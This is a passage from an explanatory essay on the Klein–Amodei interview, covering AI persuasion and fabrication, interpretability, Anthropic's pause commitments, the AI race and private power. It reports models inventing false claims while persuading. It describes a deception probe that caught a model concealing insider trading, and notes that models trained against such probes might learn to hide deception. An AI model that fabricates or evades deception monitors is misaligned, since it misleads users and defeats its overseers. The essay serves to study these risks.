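Klein was also troubled by how easily the models made things up. He cited the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's book *On Bullshit*, which argues that a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true as long as it serves his purpose. Klein thought AI was the perfect bullshitter. He had once asked an early GPT model for a college application essay about a childhood car accident he never had, and it produced a moving account of his recovery through martial arts. He said that people usually have to work at their lies, and that nobody is prepared for a speaker that can lie without effort.

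Amodei worried that AI would mislead readers who treat polished writing as a rough sign of reliability. On the internet, clear, grammatical writing is more likely to be accurate than a badly written rant, but a model writes just as well when someone has told it to deceive.

Later experiments support both men. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners' feeling that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

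The models also behave more like Frankfurt's bullshitter than his liar. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. When they told another model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. This may also explain Anthropic's 2024 result, since a model allowed to invent statistics can fit more of them into 250 words, and the quantity may have persuaded readers more than the deceit.

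### Looking inside the model

Amodei accepted most of Klein's description but saw one reason for hope. He said that researchers had sometimes found signals inside a model that differ when it produces something false, even though its answers alone may make it seem indifferent to truth. He thought this was because a model learns from text that mixes truth with error, and can predict that text better if it keeps track of which is which. For example, he said Claude 3 Opus could add 20-digit numbers with about 99.9 per cent accuracy, far better than the sums it had seen online, because learning the rule is simpler than imitating everyone's mistakes. Developers might use such signals to detect lies or to train models to be more honest.

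The argument is plausible for arithmetic, where one rule covers every case. It is less convincing for a disputed historical fact or last week's news, where a model may have no better information than its sources. A lie detector also can't catch an honest mistake, because a model that has learned something false may show no internal signs of lying.

Klein doubted that interpretability, the effort to understand what happens inside models, could keep up. He said the celebrated results he had read about concerned tiny models, and compared the situation to understanding an inchworm's mind while trying to build a superintelligence. Amodei replied that researchers were making substantial progress on models from about six months earlier. He shared Klein's concern about speed, and said Anthropic was putting as many resources into the work as it could while keeping up with the market.

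Klein's inchworm comparison was soon out of date about the size of the models researchers could study. In May 2024, Anthropic's researchers announced that they had identified millions of features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released less than three months earlier. Some of the features related to deception. But Klein still had a point about how little anyone understood of the model. The researchers believed they had found only a small part of what it contained, and that finding the rest with the same method would take far more computing power than training the model had.

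Researchers have made progress on lie detection. In February 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built a probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a score for deception. They trained it on honest and dishonest answers from the open model Llama 3.3 70B and tested it in new situations, such as when the model concealed insider trading. When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers. The researchers still judged it too weak to be a robust defence.

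One reason is that most of the probe's alarms would be wrong if deception were rare. Suppose a model deceives someone in one answer out of 1,000. In 100,000 answers, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptions but would also raise 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. A company could use the probe to choose which conversations to examine more closely, but an alarm alone would not be enough to conclude that a model had lied. Training a model to lower its score on the probe is also risky, because the model might learn to hide the signal and keep deceiving. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still admitted doubt about covert abilities, much of which a reliable lie detector would have removed.

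### Defences and the missing threshold

Amodei offered Klein two other defences, company policy and legislation. Anthropic bans the use of Claude for political campaigning, lobbying and coordinated deception, but he said that it cannot make other companies do the same, and that an American law would not bind foreign governments with their own models. Refusals do hinder influence operations somewhat. ChatGPT declined to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). However, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that operators increasingly combine several companies' models, so a ban by one company may do little more than make them switch to another.

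His second idea was to use AI to strengthen people's own scepticism and reasoning. He said that new kinds of online scam catch many people at first, and that some of those people then develop an "immune system". He admitted he had no clear idea how to bring this about. Warning labels look like a poor substitute, since research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. They also cite experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories, and others in which chatbots talked people into them. Models can evidently help people reason better, but whoever instructs a model decides whether it does.

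Amodei had expected persuasion to fall under ASL-4, but it never became a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, set out formal thresholds for weapons and automated AI research. In a footnote, Anthropic recognised the risk from highly persuasive models but said it did not yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it. OpenAI made persuasion one of four tracked risks in its own framework in December 2023, but removed it in April 2025 and left the problem to its usage rules.

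Poor measurement was a fair reason for caution in 2024, when Anthropic's main evidence was a set of short essays. It is a weaker reason now that researchers can measure the gap between models and world-champion debaters. Models would already have crossed a threshold of "more persuasive than trained professionals in a written conversation". But the policy covers only catastrophes, and nobody has worked out how large an effect in a 14-minute experiment would correspond to a catastrophe outside it.

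## Why build what you warn about: the race and private power

Amodei spent much of the interview describing dangers that his own company was helping to create, and Klein asked him to justify that. Anthropic had argued that researchers must build powerful models to learn how to make them safe. But Klein said that everyone then builds them, companies and countries end up racing, and "there's always a reason that you can justify why you have to keep going".

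In *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, Amodei accepted the description and said that safety research needs the larger models, that someone less safe will build them if Anthropic does not, and that the race can still trap everyone in it. He said he did not have the answer and had only limited ability to affect the outcome.

Klein's objection still stands, because a justification that holds whatever happens gives a company no way to decide when to stop. Amodei's case depends on four claims, some easier to check than others: that safety research needs the largest models, that less careful developers would take Anthropic's place, that the benefits of AI will exceed its harms, and that a leading company can draw others into similar rules.

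### What the record supports

Amodei has good evidence that safety researchers need capable models. He wrote in September 2026 that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compared studying those models to researching human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Nobody could have learned much about swarms of hacking agents from GPT-2. But researchers can study a large model without building it themselves. Apollo Research tested its lie detector on an open model made by Meta, and Anthropic now gives outside evaluators access similar to what its own employees have. The need for capable models explains why someone had to build them, but not why the field needed another company at the frontier.

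The claim about replacement is partly obvious, since OpenAI and Google would have carried on without Anthropic, and Amodei pointed out that even a law stopping every American company would not stop the rest of the world. Showing that the others are less careful is harder, because Amodei says that incidents similar to the OpenAI swarm, though less severe, have happened at Anthropic. How much Anthropic has sped up its rivals is also hard to know, though Amodei conceded in November that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is drawing other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top on safety. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

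Amodei forecasts that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even if he is right and AI would be enormously beneficial overall, it could still be worth delaying. Suppose a year's delay forgoes benefits worth B and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, and the catastrophe would do harm L. The delay is worthwhile if Δp × L is greater than B. If the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the lost benefits, cutting the probability by more than 0.1 percentage points is enough. By September 2026 Amodei was making a similar argument, that an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk.

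He has the most direct evidence for the race to the top. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also quickly followed the RSP with similar frameworks, which fits his theory, though the British government had asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

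Rivals have also been quick to agree in public. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. But frameworks and endorsements require little sacrifice, and Anthropic decided that it could not count on the others to follow when restraint required more.

### A pause that depends on rivals

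Since Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, its firmest promises to delay have depended on its competitors. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on the others and all can end up worse off. It argues that if one developer stops to improve its safeguards while the rest continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. In June it argued that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

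The terms are in Appendix A of version 3.4 of the policy. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
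| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race against at least one careless competitor, which is the case Amodei worries about most. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Amodei noted in November that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes this case likely. Anthropic has therefore made its strongest commitments for situations in which stopping would put it at the least disadvantage. It can still act without a trigger, as it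 did when it delayed its next model by six weeks.

The conditions rest on a sound idea. Companies that would each stop if the others did can agree to stop if each can check what the others are doing. This is why Amodei regards embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with employee-like access, as the key step in his plan to slow down. Without them, Anthropic may never get the "strong evidence" its promises depend on.

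Anthropic also leaves itself room to argue that its models add little to the danger other companies already pose. To illustrate Klein's objection, suppose five developers each create an independent 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵), and if one developer withdraws, it falls only to 7.8 per cent. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place, so all five continue.

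Anthropic has set conditions on its own use of this argument. If it relies on the argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, must both approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide.

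### "Like a king?"

Klein suggested that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, regulators might also have to build powerful models to understand them. Amodei expected some governments to try but saw practical difficulties, such as spending $100 billion on a model while recruiting under government hiring rules. He was more confident that governments should use and adapt existing models to learn their strengths and dangers.

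Amodei then raised the concern himself that, if his forecasts were right, companies like Anthropic could become much more powerful than the social media companies. People sometimes asked him what he would do with artificial general intelligence once he had built it, and whether he would cure diseases or create a particular kind of society. He said his reaction was "who do you think you're talking to? Like a king?" He thought private control was perhaps acceptable for now, but that so much concentrated power would ultimately be undemocratic.

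Klein had heard this from the heads of most AI companies, and it reminded him of St Augustine's prayer for chastity, "but not yet". Amazon had just invested $2.75 billion in Anthropic and would not want its investment nationalised. He also recalled OpenAI's board, which fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Klein was convinced that the dispute had not been about safety, but it had shown that a board created to press the off switch could not do so. He knew of no case in which the private sector had built something so powerful and then handed it to the public at the height of its power.

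Amodei said Klein was right to be sceptical. He thought the government's role would become a serious question at around ASL-4, and that companies might then hand over the most dangerous capabilities "without fully turning off the commercial tap". On the comparison with Augustine, who prayed to be made chaste but not yet, he said "not now" did not mean waiting until he was old and grey.

The precedent he cites of wartime industry supports only part of this. In the Second World War, the American government ordered carmakers to stop making civilian cars and paid them to make weapons. But it already had the legal power to do that, and the carmakers went back to their old business after the war. Amodei was proposing that companies give up some of their most valuable technology, perhaps permanently, under an arrangement nobody had designed.

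Anthropic never defined ASL-4 in full, so the point Amodei had set for this discussion lost its meaning. A dangerous capability still arrived with Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software, and Anthropic limited its release in 2026, as To Vima reported. This may well have been prudent, but it meant that a private company decided who could use a technology Amodei described as strategically important to nations.

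### Chips and the race between countries

Amodei was more certain about which countries should lead. He wanted the largest share of chips and data centres to be in the United States and allied democracies, because he found the combination of AI and authoritarian government very frightening. He said the supply of advanced chips, many of them made in Taiwan, might become the biggest geopolitical issue of the time. He also expected a shortage of chips and electricity within a few years, and saw the shortage as a chance to govern the technology.

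Amodei developed this into a foreign policy in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. He argues that a country even three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He doesn't assume that democracies will use the technology well, and asks them to ban fully autonomous weapons at home and to stop agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk for analysis.

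Amodei thinks the international race limits how long companies can wait. He says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of it if China did not slow down too. On this reasoning, tighter chip controls would lengthen the lead and allow more time for safety work. But Amodei also wants China to cooperate on slowing down, and Chinese leaders may doubt the motives of a country that is trying to keep them behind.

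### From limited rules to a waiting period

Amodei's proposals became much stronger during 2026. In January, he asked for limited rules in *The Adolescence of Technology*, because regulation can destroy economic value and often backfires. He thought much stronger action might eventually be right, but only with better evidence of imminent and specific danger.

By June he thought the evidence had arrived, mainly because of Mythos. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares powerful models to aircraft, which regulators test before allowing them to fly. Under its proposal, independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should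 block dangerous AI* (2026) said Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* extended this to unreleased models. The government could block training as well as release, and companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Companies would have to accept embedded evaluators, and could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successor.

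The waiting period is meant to slow the loop in which AI builds better AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this in an existing mathematical model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself, but they fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. The capability thresholds might slow companies more, depending on where legislators set them.

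In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and compared Amodei's first plan to slowing down to 50. He now thinks slowing down to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

### The stock market and the Trust

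Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq in November at $83 a share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 Amodei recommended as a sign of pressure from investors and the race. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not enough to delay the listing. Karpf also doubts the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, who are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

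Anthropic's main protection against its shareholders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, its trustees had no financial stake in the company and were to choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without their consent. Under the current safety policy, the Trust can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, but the board only has to consult it before changing the policy. The Trust has real powers, as OpenAI's board did, but nobody knows how the Trust would fare in a confrontation like that board's, with far more money at stake.

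Anthropic has also proposed a more direct answer to the problem of the king. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, every frontier company restrict the ability of its staff, including the chief executive, to bypass the rules on using its models internally. But this is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

### The charge of regulatory capture

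Some critics think Amodei wants regulation because it would help Anthropic. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and informal adviser to President Trump, has accused the company's leaders of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning they want to shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he made the same charge against the November plan. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) makes an economic version of the argument, saying that Anthropic cannot afford for a few companies to lose their hold on the market unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

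This could happen through compliance costs. A $20 million test would add 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion model and 10 per cent to that of a $200 million one. Rules that slow every leading company equally also tend to preserve their order. Amodei made this point in September, when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Sacks also fears a ban on open models, which anyone can download and run. This worry has some basis, since no government can reverse a release once thousands of people have copies.

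Amodei answers that his rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and he wants safeguards against political favouritism. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new rules, and states to be free to pass stricter laws. A company trying to use regulation to shield itself from competitors would be unlikely to ask for either. The proposals would still burden a challenger just as it caught up with the leaders. But a rule that benefits Anthropic can also reduce risk, so legislators need to judge its effects and make sure that the companies do not write the details.

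Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks made a simpler point in September, that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. Amodei replies that a company acting alone mostly gives up its place in the race, and that some forms of joint action are legally difficult without government support. Competition law, for example, can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Anthropic's own six-week delay shows that Sacks was right about short pauses.

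### Who decided to build it?

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Lovely (2026) argues that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build a general substitute for human labour at all. Amodei made that choice himself while believing that the technology might threaten human extinction, and now offers the public a say in how to manage it. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who invented nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use.

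Amodei replies that he has written hundreds of pages calling for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. In a CBS interview in September, he said he would give the technology to "the right combination of governments". When the interviewer asked whether he would hand over the company, he spoke only of "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance", and said it would take years. He feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. In June he had similarly concluded that neither companies nor governments could safely have full control and that each needed checks on its power.

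This is a good reason not to hand everything to one president or one ministry, but it does not answer Lovely's question about consent. Amodei usually replies that others would build the technology anyway, but he could say the same if a country had voted against it. Lovely also points out that Amodei thinks a "country of geniuses in a data center" could exist as early as 2027, but expects joint government oversight to take years. If Amodei is right about both, private companies will control the technology when it arrives.
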